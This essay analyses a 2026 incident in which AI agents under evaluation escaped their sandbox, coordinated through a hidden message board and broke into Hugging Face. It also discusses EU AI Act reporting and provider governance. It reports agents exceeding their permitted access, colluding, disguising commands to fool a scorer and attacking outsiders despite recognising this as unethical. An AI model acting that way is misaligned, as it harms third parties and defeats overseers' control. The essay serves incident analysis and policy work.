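The test, ExploitGym, uses 898 tasks to measure whether a model can turn a specified software flaw into a working attack. To pass, an agent must retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it switched off the filters that normally block hacking requests and relied on a sandbox to contain the agents.

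Two models were involved. A research model about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol caused most of the trouble. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and did not intend to release it. The other model was GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to customers but ran with reduced safeguards in this case.

According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the agents had no direct internet access but could download software packages through an internal server. They found previously unknown flaws in that server and used it to reach the internet. They also used the server to leave each other messages, although each agent was supposed to work alone.

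Once online, the agents found login credentials that some Hugging Face users had exposed publicly. They used these and flaws in the site's software to run commands on 41 of its production machines. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling one small part of the system to having administrator-level access across several clusters of machines. They also took private data and four private code repositories.

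| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Agents in training leave each other notes on the package server, and some reach the internet through it |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call team sees no need to stop it |
| 5 July | Staff discover that agents have taken over the package server, and take it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber evaluations |
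| 8–9 July | Agents set up a new message board and reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which cuts off their access on 13 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in without knowing who was responsible |
| 19–20 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems leads it to the connection with Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly admits that its models were responsible |
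| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model |

### What the agents were trying to achieve

OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spend six days on its premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents used the message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

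Only a small share of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched found the board. But of 533 agents that had been on it for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part. Their recorded reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because it might help the group.

METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how their test's automated scorer worked, whereas early reports, such as Fortune (2026), described them as looking for the answers. The agents had already worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, but they expected the scorer to read the record of their work and reject a flag they had not obtained in the intended way. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never set up that check, so the agents could have submitted their flags and passed.

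OpenAI's report still describes the agents as trying to find solutions online. METR's explanation is more convincing because it accounts for why agents that could already produce the answers kept going. It isn't certain, though, because the investigators had to rely heavily on AI tools to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. The main tool was GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation.

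Faulty tasks made the behaviour more likely. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and some of those were probably impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI also found that agents became more likely to join the board the longer it let them work.

The two reports are hard to reconcile on whether the agents falsified their records. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it examined included at least one disguised action, in which an agent appeared to run one command but ran another. OpenAI wrote that no such attempt it had observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, so it did not respond to this claim. The disguised actions METR found were small trials meant to fool the scorer, not people, but they are still a warning to any provider whose safety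 case depends on reading its agents' logs.

### Why OpenAI did not stop it earlier

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had several chances to prevent the break-in. The clearest came on 5 July, when staff found that agents had gained administrator control of the package server. Staff blocked the flaws they knew about, removed a login that many agents shared, and restarted the evaluations two days later. The agents found another way out within about a day.

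Those repairs were all security measures, which closed particular routes but did not change the agents' tendency to attack whatever kept them from a passing score. The leaders of the incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand its significance, although an internal team had seen agents using one in May. A security engineer could reasonably see the problem as a faulty server, but someone responsible for the models' behaviour might have asked why hundreds of supposedly separate agents were cooperating.

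Hugging Face noticed the attack first. It reported the break-in to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It also reconstructed 17,613 of the agents' actions, a total Dubach takes from the company's timeline. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

Two days later, an alert revealed unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems. Investigators then found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after its own investigation, which suggested that both companies were dealing with the same attack.

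### A sandbox for weights and a sandbox for agents

OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems, and the barrier that failed was OpenAI's own. Lin and colleagues' distinction, based on intent, is of little help here, because Hugging Face's chief executive saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part and it is far from clear what it would mean for 700 agents to intend harm. Khlaaf's distinction applies more clearly. The break-in was a safety failure for OpenAI, because its models harmed outsiders, and a security failure for Hugging Face.

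The Code of Practice counts AI models among the possible insider threats under Commitment 6, on security, but the danger it describes is self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own weights out of secure storage. Appendix 4.4 so lists sandboxes as a way to reduce that risk and does not mention protecting outsiders from the model.

OpenAI does not mention any agent copying model weights in its account of the incident. Even if the company had kept its weights perfectly protected on separate machines, the agents could still have broken into Hugging Face in the same way. The commitment also concerns unauthorised access to the provider's own model and infrastructure, which do not include Hugging Face's servers.

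A sandbox can be good enough to keep a model's weights in and still be far too weak to contain an agent. A limit of one megabyte per second on outgoing data would stretch the theft of a terabyte of weights to more than eleven days. But a set of commands for attacking another company might take up only 200 kilobytes, which would get out in a fifth of a second.

Commitment 5, on safety, fits the attack on Hugging Face better. It covers any source of systemic risk, and every Signatory must assess the risks of loss of control and cyber offence. One objection is that the incident was neither. The Code describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and OpenAI could shut the agents down once it noticed them. Cyber offence mainly means helping people carry out large-scale attacks, whereas the incident was one serious break-in and some smaller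 misuse of other services.

Commitment 5 requires a provider to keep the risk acceptable before any large-scale harm occurs, which weakens the objection. For several days OpenAI was not directing its agents and did not know what they were doing. A model that breaks into a real company without instructions is good evidence that both risks are higher than its developer assumed. The commitment's list of examples is not exhaustive. It omits sandboxes but includes ways to make a model's reasoning visible and tools for monitoring incidents among agents, both of which would have been useful here.

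Commitment 6 applies to what the agents did inside OpenAI. On 19 July they gained administrator control of a cluster in the company's research environment and obtained access tokens for the service that stores its passwords and keys. This was unauthorised access by an insider threat, even though it played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. It could also have helped the agents reach the model weights. Whether OpenAI fell short of the commitment depends on how well the weights were protected, which its account of the incident does not explain.

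So both commitments applied to the incident, but for different reasons, and a provider should design its sandbox to satisfy both. If sandboxes were treated purely as security measures, providers of models less capable than a downloadable one would not need them, because Commitment 6 exempts those models. Such a model could still attack outsiders during a test.

### Testing a dangerous model with its safeguards off

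A provider cannot avoid the problem by leaving every safeguard on, because the Code requires evaluators to test a model's full capabilities. A filter that blocks hacking requests would make a hacking test meaningless. During the test, containment has to prevent much of the harm that filters prevent in the public product.

Some safeguards, however, do not interfere with the measurement. OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and surrounding software used in its products. In these preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also found that a second model, which reviews risky actions before they happen, would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. A provider could keep such a reviewer running during a test because it can stop an agent from leaving the sandbox while still letting it attack the intended target.

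These results come from OpenAI itself. A hundredfold reduction is also less reassuring when a company runs tens of thousands of agents. Cutting the number of attackers from 700 to 7 might not have prevented the break-in. The seven would have lacked the help of hundreds of others, but a single agent found the first way to make Hugging Face's servers disclose confidential data. Better behaviour makes an escape less likely, but the sandbox still has to withstand any agents that try to escape.

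OpenAI drew a similar lesson and is adding independent layers of protection to its research systems, along with more monitoring of its models' reasoning.

### The breaches at Anthropic

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its own models had broken into three organisations during cybersecurity tests. It had searched more than 140,000 past test runs for such cases, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. The company blamed a misconfiguration that left supposedly isolated test environments connected to the internet, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026).

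OpenAI's agents broke through a barrier, but Anthropic had left its barrier open. Claude also used simpler methods, getting in through weak passwords or systems that required no login. An automatic check for an internet connection before each run would probably have prevented Claude's breaches, but it would not have revealed the unknown flaws that OpenAI's agents exploited.

The misconfiguration let Claude reach real organisations, but it doesn't explain why Claude attacked them. A model taking part in a hacking exercise may innocently assume that everything it can reach belongs to the exercise. A provider could reduce that danger by giving the model a precise list of permitted targets and training it to stop when it meets anything else. This would be a safety mitigation, and it would still help when someone forgets to close a connection.

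Three breaches in 140,000 runs is a low rate, about one in 47,000. It is weak evidence of how Claude behaves when it has the chance to attack outsiders, because many of the runs may have had no working internet connection.

### When a provider has to report

Commitment 9 gives a Signatory five days to report to the AI Office after learning that its model played a part in a cyberattack, but only two if the model played a part in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report can be brief, and a fuller one follows once the incident is over.

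OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in on 20 July, so it had until 25 July to notify the Commission. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed on 23 July that OpenAI had done so, according to Swissinfo's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*. OpenAI therefore seems to have met the deadline, though the Commission did not reveal what the notification contained.

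A deadline of this kind is stricter for a company with good monitoring than for one with poor monitoring, because a company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed. OpenAI learned of its agents' involvement nine days after they entered Hugging Face's production systems. An alert about OpenAI's own infrastructure led to the discovery, which might have come much later if the agents had left that infrastructure alone.

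The Act's own definition of a serious incident is harder to apply. It covers an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Taylor Wessing (2025) sets out this definition in connection with the separate rules for high-risk systems. Cyberattacks are not listed, so a break-in counts only if it leads to one of these harms.

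The break-in at Hugging Face might qualify as serious harm to property, if property includes computer systems that the owner has to repair. It might also qualify as a breach of fundamental rights protections, if the private data included personal information about people in the Union. Both arguments are plausible, but a provider that has not signed the Code could dispute them. Such a provider would also not be bound by the Code's five-day deadline, only by the Act's duty to report "without undue delay".

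Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that this incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be. The circumstances support that concern. GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the market, and its agents ran commands on at least one Hugging Face machine. If only the research model had taken part, OpenAI could have argued that the Act did not apply, because it never intended to release that model. The victim was also identifiable and had already published an account of the attack.

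Near misses are an even larger gap. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* points out that the Act defines a serious incident by harm that has occurred, although the law is otherwise about risk. If OpenAI had shut the agents down for good on 5 July, it would probably have had nothing to report. The agents had already taken over a server and, in earlier runs, reached the internet, but no outsider had suffered serious harm. Yet a warning then would have been much more useful to other developers than one after the break-in.

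OpenAI's later conduct shows how much room for interpretation the definition leaves. In September, independent researchers revealed that its agents had targeted RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, in May. A Commission spokesperson said the company had not filed a formal report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The company also had not reported a case in which its agents used a German-language website as a message board. OpenAI said the agents had used RubyGems for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the claim that they had tried to exploit security flaws.

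If OpenAI is right about RubyGems, it may have had no duty to report. But in that case only the company could judge whether the incident was serious, and the public learned of it from outsiders. A duty to report attempts as well as successful attacks would remove some of this uncertainty, though the AI Office would need enough staff to read the reports. Reporting need not be a heavy burden for the provider. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has published a template for these models and says that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

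California officials said the break-in at Hugging Face fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. GovAI also criticises the European rules for not requiring an independent investigation. METR's work depended on OpenAI's consent, and OpenAI set the dates it covered and could redact confidential information. The agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, which is what a regulator would most want to know.

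### The Commission's response

The Commission was reassuring at first, with Regnier speaking in July of "good collaboration" with OpenAI. A week later, after Anthropic's disclosure, officials said the incidents showed why developers need to monitor their models, and that the Commission might follow up more formally, as CNA's *EU says necessary to monitor high risk AI systems* reports.

By October, the AI Office had sent both companies formal requests, and the Commission's tone was firmer. Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen told a summit in Dublin that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control", according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which cites Euronews. She also said that the existing rules cover a model's whole lifecycle, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

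Critics say that the Act does not cover these tests. The Commission might reply that the Act's exclusion for research and testing does not extend to tests in real-world conditions, an exception that Hardwareluxx mentions. The agents did end up in real-world conditions, but the Act uses the phrase for planned trials outside the laboratory, and OpenAI had planned to keep its tests inside. The wording therefore suggests that a company that carefully organises a trial on real systems has more duties than one whose agents reach them by accident, which would be odd. A safer argument for the Commission is that GPT-5.6 Sol, a model already on the market, was involved.

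## How a provider can organise the work to cover both duties

The OpenAI staff who dealt with the damaged package server in July 2026 did not know or understand what another internal team had already seen the agents do. Commitment 8 of the Code of Practice addresses such gaps by requiring a Signatory to define who manages systemic risk at every level of the company, give those people adequate resources and promote a healthy risk culture. The commitment does not separate safety from security, so one chain of responsibility has to cover jailbreaks, stolen weights and tests that go wrong.

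### Who answers for what

Measure 8.1 in the European Commission's text of the Code sets out four responsibilities. Oversight means supervising how the company assesses and reduces systemic risk. Ownership means managing the risks, including the response to serious incidents. Support and monitoring means helping the owners and checking their work, for instance by doing risk assessments. Assurance means telling the board, or another independent body, whether the company's processes and measures are adequate.

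A company can allocate these responsibilities to suit its own structure, but under the Code it is presumed to comply if it adopts this arrangement. A board committee has oversight. The executives who run research and product development own the risks. At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors them, and must not also run research or product development. The head of internal audit, or someone in a similar role, provides assurance. Small and mid-sized companies can give oversight mainly to one board member and have the board periodically review the risk processes.

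The head of product is responsible for the risk because she can delay a release or cancel a feature, whereas a safety officer without that power can only object. She is also under pressure to accept the risk, so the separate executive is there to notice when she gives in.

The arrangement resembles the "three lines of defence" that the *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) suggests for developers. Research is the first line and reports to the chief executive. Risk management is the second and reports to the board or its risk committee. Internal audit is the third and reports to the board or its audit committee. The profile allows the technical safety team and the security team to be part of the second line.

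That works if the two teams only advise and check. But in many companies the safety team builds the filters and the security team runs the access controls, so both would be checking their own work. The Code's presumption doesn't prevent this, because it bars the monitoring executive only from running the business activities that create the risk. A chief risk officer could manage the team that builds the filters, report to the board that the filters work, and still satisfy the presumption.

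The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (28 October 2026) focuses on Measure 8.1 because it most needs clarification. It interprets the measure by its ordinary wording, legal context and purpose, and draws on the EU law principles of proportionality and *effet utile* (reading a rule so that it has a practical effect). It also compares the measures with good practice in other safety-critical industries and suggests priorities for implementing each one, with a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1.

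This method would probably count against the chief risk officer arrangement in a large company, since monitoring has little practical effect if people monitor themselves. Proportionality might excuse it in a company of 40 people. The report is written as an answer to a research question, so it looks more like a study than official guidance, and a provider could probably depart from it with good reasons.

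Many providers have a research team that trains models, a safeguards team that builds filters and watches for misuse, and a security team that protects the company's systems. The four responsibilities could apply to these teams as follows.

| Responsibility | Who has it | Safety example | Security example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Risk committee of the board | Asks why the filters are good enough for release | Asks why the Security Goal leaves out foreign states |
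| Ownership | Heads of research and product, who assign each control to a lead in one of the three teams | Delays a release after a new jailbreak | Stops a training run after an intrusion |
| Support and monitoring | Chief risk officer, with a small group of testers who build no controls | Attacks the model | Attacks the company's network |
| Assurance | Head of internal audit, with outside reviewers | Checks that the jailbreak tests took place as reported | Checks that the list of people with access to the weights is accurate |

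The security team is the hardest to place, because it usually serves the whole company and has its own lead. The head of research should still be accountable for the risk of theft from the research computers, while the security lead runs the controls that reduce it. If researchers want to skip a control to finish an experiment sooner, the head of research has to approve the exception and answer for it, instead of leaving the security team to argue with the researchers.

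Under Measure 8.2, the company's management bodies must oversee the allocation of staff, money, information and computing power to everyone with one of these responsibilities. Computing power is easy to forget, but people testing a model's capabilities need many of the same processors that the research team wants for the next model, and the research team will usually get them unless someone senior reserves a share for testing.

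Measure 8.3 lists signs of a healthy risk culture, such as staff using the internal reporting channels and saying in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns. A company that runs agents overnight can test its culture by considering whether a junior engineer on call would stop an expensive evaluation without asking permission, and what would happen to her if it turned out to be a false alarm.

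### A register of controls

A provider could keep a register that lists each control once, with its owner and evidence. This would help it answer the AI Office faster and show which controls have no owner. According to Mondaq, the AI Office's first requests to leading developers covered both security and evaluations, so no single team could answer them. The Code does not require a provider to keep its evidence in one place, and under Measure 10.1 a Signatory can compile much of it when the AI Office asks.

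The following register is an illustration for a provider that sells access to a closed model and also tests agents internally.

| Control | Objective | Commitment | Owner | Evidence | Event that triggers review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output filters | Block dangerous answers | 5 | Safeguards lead | Share of jailbreak attempts that succeed; share of harmless requests refused | A new universal jailbreak, or new tools for the model |
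| Vetted access | Approve only suitable users; keep others out of their accounts | 5 and 6 | Safeguards lead | Results of fake applications and simulated account thefts | A stolen account, or a new group of customers |
| Usage logs | Reveal misuse by customers and activity by intruders | 5 and 6 | Safeguards lead | Time taken to notice simulated misuse and a simulated intruder | Misuse that outsiders noticed first |
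| Rate limits | Slow automated jailbreaks; slow the removal of weights | 5 and 6 | Security lead | Measured time to send 10,000 requests from many accounts, and to move a dummy file the size of the weights | A new interface, or a faster connection |
| Sandboxes | Keep agents away from outsiders; keep weights inside | 5 and 6 | Research lead | Attempts by agents and human testers to get out | Any unexpected outside connection, even a harmless one |
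| Training-data checks | Remove dangerous material; detect tampering | 5 and 6 | Research lead | Share of planted test documents found; alerts after a test change to a stored file | A new data source, or an unexplained pattern in the data |
| Encryption of weights | Make a copied file useless without the key | 6 | Security lead | Failed attempts to read a copy; a complete list of keys | A lost key, or a new storage site |
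| Limits on staff access to weights | Leave few people able to copy them | 6 | Security lead | Access check at least every six months; simulated insider theft | A copy on an unregistered device |

The owner is a named person rather than a department, so that someone specific can be reached at any hour. The owner shouldn't run the main test of her own control. In this example, the chief risk officer's testers run it and record the result.

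Many of the triggers come from the Code. Under Measure 1.3, a Signatory has to reassess its whole framework every 12 months, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework or its own adherence to it is failing. These reasons include mitigations becoming much less effective, and serious incidents or near misses that suggest an unacceptable risk. Near misses with similar models also count, so a break-in by one company's agents could be a reason for another company to examine its own sandboxes. Under Measure 7.6, material changes to a model's capabilities, tools or uses are reasons to update the report to the AI Office.

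Five of the eight controls serve both commitments. If the safeguards team and the security team each list the sandbox in their own register, each may assume that the other is looking after the part it has not tested. A single entry with two objectives prevents this, as long as the control has to pass a separate test for each objective.

A tester could check the sandbox by placing a one-terabyte dummy file where the weights would normally be and trying to move it out. If an alarm stops the transfer after a few gigabytes, the sandbox has met its security objective. The tester could then have an agent try to send one short message to an outside address. If the message arrives, the sandbox has failed its safety objective. The register should then show the whole control as failed until someone repairs it, because an average of the two results, or a pass from the security team, would hide the problem.

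The training-data check also needs two tests. Suppose testers plant 200 suspicious documents in a copy of the data and the check finds 190, or 95%. In the 2025 experiment by Anthropic and its partners, 250 poisoned documents worked but 100 did not work reliably. If the check caught 95% of 250 poisoned documents, about 12 would remain, far fewer than 100, though a real attacker might write documents harder to spot than the planted ones. This test doesn't measure whether the check detects tampering inside the company, so the tester also has to alter a file already in storage and see whether comparing it with the protected original raises an alert.

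Recording both commitments also stops a security engineer from retiring the sandbox to save money once the model becomes exempt from Commitment 6.

### Where the next improvement should go

A register shows whether each control works, but not which one to improve first. A simple calculation can help with that choice. Suppose a provider estimates that, over the next few years, there is a 2% chance that someone will cause serious harm through the model's interface and a 10% chance that someone will do so with stolen weights. If the two events are independent, the chance of avoiding both is 0.98 × 0.90 = 0.882, so the chance of at least one is 11.8%. Adding the two figures would give 12%, because that double-counts the cases in which both happen.

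| Situation | Harm through the interface | Harm through theft | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 2% | 10% | 11.8% |
| Better filters halve the risk through the interface | 1% | 10% | 10.9% |
| Better security halves the risk of theft | 2% | 5% | 6.9% |
| Better filters, but some attackers turn to theft | 1% | 11% | 11.9% |

Halving the risk through the interface reduces the total risk by 0.9 percentage points, while halving the risk of theft reduces it by 4.9. Even perfect filters would leave a 10% chance of harm. Such a provider would neglect most of its risk if it spent its whole budget on preventing jailbreaks, which customers and journalists notice.

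The estimates need not be precise. Halving the larger risk always reduces the total more than halving the smaller one, so the provider only has to be right about which route is likelier to lead to harm. If the real chance of harm through theft were 1%, the filters would deserve attention first. Judging which route is likelier is still hard, because companies see many attempted jailbreaks and few attempted thefts of weights, and a company with poor detection might not know of thefts that had occurred.

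The calculation leaves out cost. If halving the risk through the interface costs €1 million and halving the risk of theft costs €20 million, the filters reduce the total risk by 0.9 percentage points per million euros and the security work by about 0.25. The filters would then be the better first purchase, though they could never bring the total below 10%. The calculation also leaves out severity, and harm through theft may be worse because the provider cannot recall a stolen model.

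If the 2% and the 10% are correct, the total chance of harm must lie between 10%, if harm through the interface occurs only when harm through theft does too, and 12%, if the two never occur together. Assuming that the routes are independent therefore cannot make the total badly wrong, but it could seriously understate the chance of both happening, which is 0.2% if they are independent and could be as high as 2% if they are not.

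A more serious problem is that reducing one risk can change the other. The last row of the table shows a hypothetical case in which better filters lead some determined attackers to try to steal the weights instead. If this raises the risk through theft from 10% to 11%, the total risk is 11.9%, slightly higher than before. Other improvements can reduce both risks. For example, stronger logins can protect both customers' and engineers' accounts.

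Agents can also break out of a test and cause harm without a customer or thief being involved. A 3% chance of serious harm from this route would raise the original total from 11.8% to 14.4%. A provider should list the routes before estimating their risks, whether in numbers or in words such as "moderate", because omitting a route treats its risk as zero.

### When safety work and security work conflict

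Independent evaluators need versions of a model with few safeguards, because a refusal can hide what the model can do. A criminal would most like to use those same versions. Appendix 3.4 adds that evaluation teams should get, where appropriate, access to the model's internal signals and its gradients (values that show how small changes would alter the model's output). Each kind of access also gives an intruder another way in.

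Under the Code, a provider gives evaluators access and secures that access. Evaluators must have suitable information security of their own, and the provider may still run background checks on people who could reach the weights. The provider can let evaluators use the model through an API, on the provider's premises or on hardware that it supplies. It can also give fewer people access to the least protected version than to the ordinary one, by publishing different selection criteria for each.

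In evaluations for a full risk assessment, such as the one before release, Appendix 3.5 prohibits a provider from storing or analysing the evaluators' inputs and outputs in a way that undermines the tests, unless the evaluators expressly permit it. This protects the evaluators' independence, since a provider that could read the questions might train its model to pass. But it also means the accounts with the fewest safeguards can be the ones the provider monitors least. If someone stole an evaluator's login, their requests would look from the outside like part of the test.

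A provider can reduce this risk without reading the tests. It can check where each login comes from and how much data leaves, or allow access to the least protected version only from a room on its own premises. It can also ask the evaluators in advance to permit an automated search for signs of an intruder, with the results going to the security team, not the people who train the model.

Monitoring creates a different conflict because it requires records of what customers do. The AI Office chairs the Signatory Taskforce, which the European Commission describes as a way for Signatories to apply the Code consistently. At the Taskforce's fourth meeting, in July 2026, the AI Office explained how analysing a model's use after release can support risk assessment, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. Such records might contain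 a hospital's patient data, a company's source code and every jailbreak that has worked so far, so someone who stole them could do harm without access to the model.

The Code's examples of monitoring methods include "privacy-preserving logging" and analysis of metadata, such as the time and size of each request. It gives little detail on how to protect the logs, so their security depends on the general measures in Appendix 4, such as strong logins and regular software updates. Relying on these general measures is weak protection, and a provider should treat its conversation logs as a sensitive asset in their own right.

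The hardest part is deciding how long to keep logs. If a provider deletes conversations after 30 days and discovers a campaign on its fortieth day, it has lost the first ten days, which may show how the attackers got past the safeguards. One of the Code's recitals warns that information about the causes of an incident may be lost or overwritten before the provider learns of it. But keeping everything for years would give a thief far more to steal. A reasonable compromise is to delete ordinary conversations quickly, keep metadata for longer, and move anything suspicious to a separate store that few people can open. Once material becomes part of the documentation of a serious incident, Measure 9.4 requires the provider to keep it for at least five years.

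Publication is the third source of conflict. Outsiders need information about a safeguard to judge it, but a detailed description can show an attacker how to avoid it. Measure 10.2 requires a Signatory to publish summaries of its framework and model reports only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The Signatory can remove details that would weaken its mitigations or reveal sensitive commercial information.

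A provider should treat those two reasons for removing details separately. It could safely publish that 4% of jailbreak attempts succeeded in a test, but should withhold the prompts that worked. Withholding the 4% figure as well would protect its reputation rather than its filters. The safeguards lead and the security lead should each mark the details an attacker could use, and the chief risk officer should approve any other removal, because publicity staff have a reason to remove too much.

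A provider has less control over what evaluators publish after a model's release. It can usually delay publication by no more than 30 business days, with longer delays allowed only in exceptional cases, such as when disclosure would materially increase systemic risk. That is ample time to fix a filter that the company can retrain in a week, but correcting a weakness in the model's own behaviour may take longer. The owner of each control should therefore know in advance how long a repair would take.

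### What providers have to work with

A company that has not yet written a framework can begin with METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which is written as if by an imaginary developer. The November 2025 version covers both the Code and California's SB 53, and a key shows which passages come from the Code, which from the Californian law and which from neither. A company operating in both Europe and California can therefore see what it would still have to do in one if it left the other.

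The template is particularly helpful on timing, because it ties assessments to events that a register can use as triggers. The developer begins to assess systemic risk when the main training run starts, and runs quick tests whenever effective computing power doubles. The developer also tests the model after each later phase of training, and before new teams or tools get access to it.

An earlier version, from August 2025, included a sample tier for cyberattacks. A model would reach it by succeeding half the time at hacking problems that take a typical human expert eight hours. The developer would have to protect against theft at RAND's SL3 before developing such a model, and check customers' identities before releasing its advanced hacking abilities. That order makes sense because the weights exist for months before there are any customers.

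METR warns that it does not consider its example framework state of the art, or believe that it reduces risks to acceptable levels. Commitment 1 requires a state-of-the-art framework, so a company that only filled in the blanks would be adopting a document that METR itself considers inadequate.

*OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reported on 31 July that OpenAI had publicly outlined how its work on safety, security and transparency aligns with the Code. The report came two days before the Commission's enforcement powers began and 11 days after OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face. A company's account of this kind can help the AI Office know what to ask for, but it describes how the company intends to work, and the break-in is a reminder that practice can differ.

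Published frameworks have the same limitation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) lists criteria for judging them, including an executive risk officer with sufficient resources, an internal audit function, a board committee that oversees decisions about risk, and signs of a strong risk culture such as training and safety drills. These closely match Commitment 8. But a framework can meet many of the criteria just by including a role or a process, so a company could score well even if its internal auditors had never examined a sandbox.

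At its July meeting, the Signatory Taskforce also discussed "marginal-risk" clauses, which allow a provider to go ahead with a more dangerous model because competitors are releasing unsafe ones. According to CADE, the AI Office insisted that such clauses are only for exceptional circumstances and need appropriate safeguards. Digital Magazin concludes that a provider would have to document the rival model it used for comparison and the checks it still carries out, though the AI Office had not settled on a method for judging such claims.

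The person who gains most from the release should not be the one who invokes a clause like that. In the arrangement that the Code presumes adequate, the heads of research and product manage the risk, and they are the people most likely to see a rival's launch as a reason to hurry. The board's risk committee is better suited to make the decision, with a written opinion from the chief risk officer that the head of product cannot edit.

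### One team or two?

Merging the safeguards and security teams would be the simplest way to keep problems from being missed by both. Both teams deal with intelligent adversaries and need logs, and several of the most important controls serve both. In July 2026, a joint team at OpenAI might have connected the damaged server with the agents' messages, although people in the same department can also fail to share information.

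Experience outside AI gives some support to this view. DSIT, the UK's technology ministry, wrote that businesses often leave cybersecurity decisions to technical experts and consider them separately from wider business risk, which can create critical gaps in accountability. To address this, the UK government's *Cyber Governance Code of Practice* asks boards to agree who at a senior level owns cyber risk and to make sure it is part of the organisation's wider risk management. This supports joint leadership more than a joint team, since a board can follow the advice without merging teams.

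The first argument against merging the cybersecurity and safety teams is that the two duties need different experts. A merged team would soon split into specialist groups again, and the group its leader understood less well might have less experienced managers.

A stronger objection to merging the teams concerns access. One aim of Appendix 4 is to limit how many people can reach the weights without going through protected interfaces. Suppose 15 security engineers have that access and the company merges them with 60 people who work on filters. If the new team shares one set of permissions, the number of insiders who could steal the weights rises from 15 to 75. The company could keep separate permissions, but it would then still have two teams when it comes to access, which matters most for preventing theft.

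A merged budget also tends to go to the most visible problem. New jailbreaks appear in public every week, while successful protection against theft is hard to see. In the example with a 10% risk through theft, a joint manager would be wrong to assign most of her staff to jailbreaks, even though that would be a sensible response to the messages she receives each day.

A large provider is therefore better off with two teams, as long as they share one executive who monitors both, one register of controls and one incident leader with the authority to stop a model. The incident leader is the most important of these. When an alert arrives, she should ask the security team how the intruder got in and, if a model was involved, ask the safeguards team why it was trying to get in. A provider with 30 employees can reasonably use a single team, but someone outside that team should still test its work.
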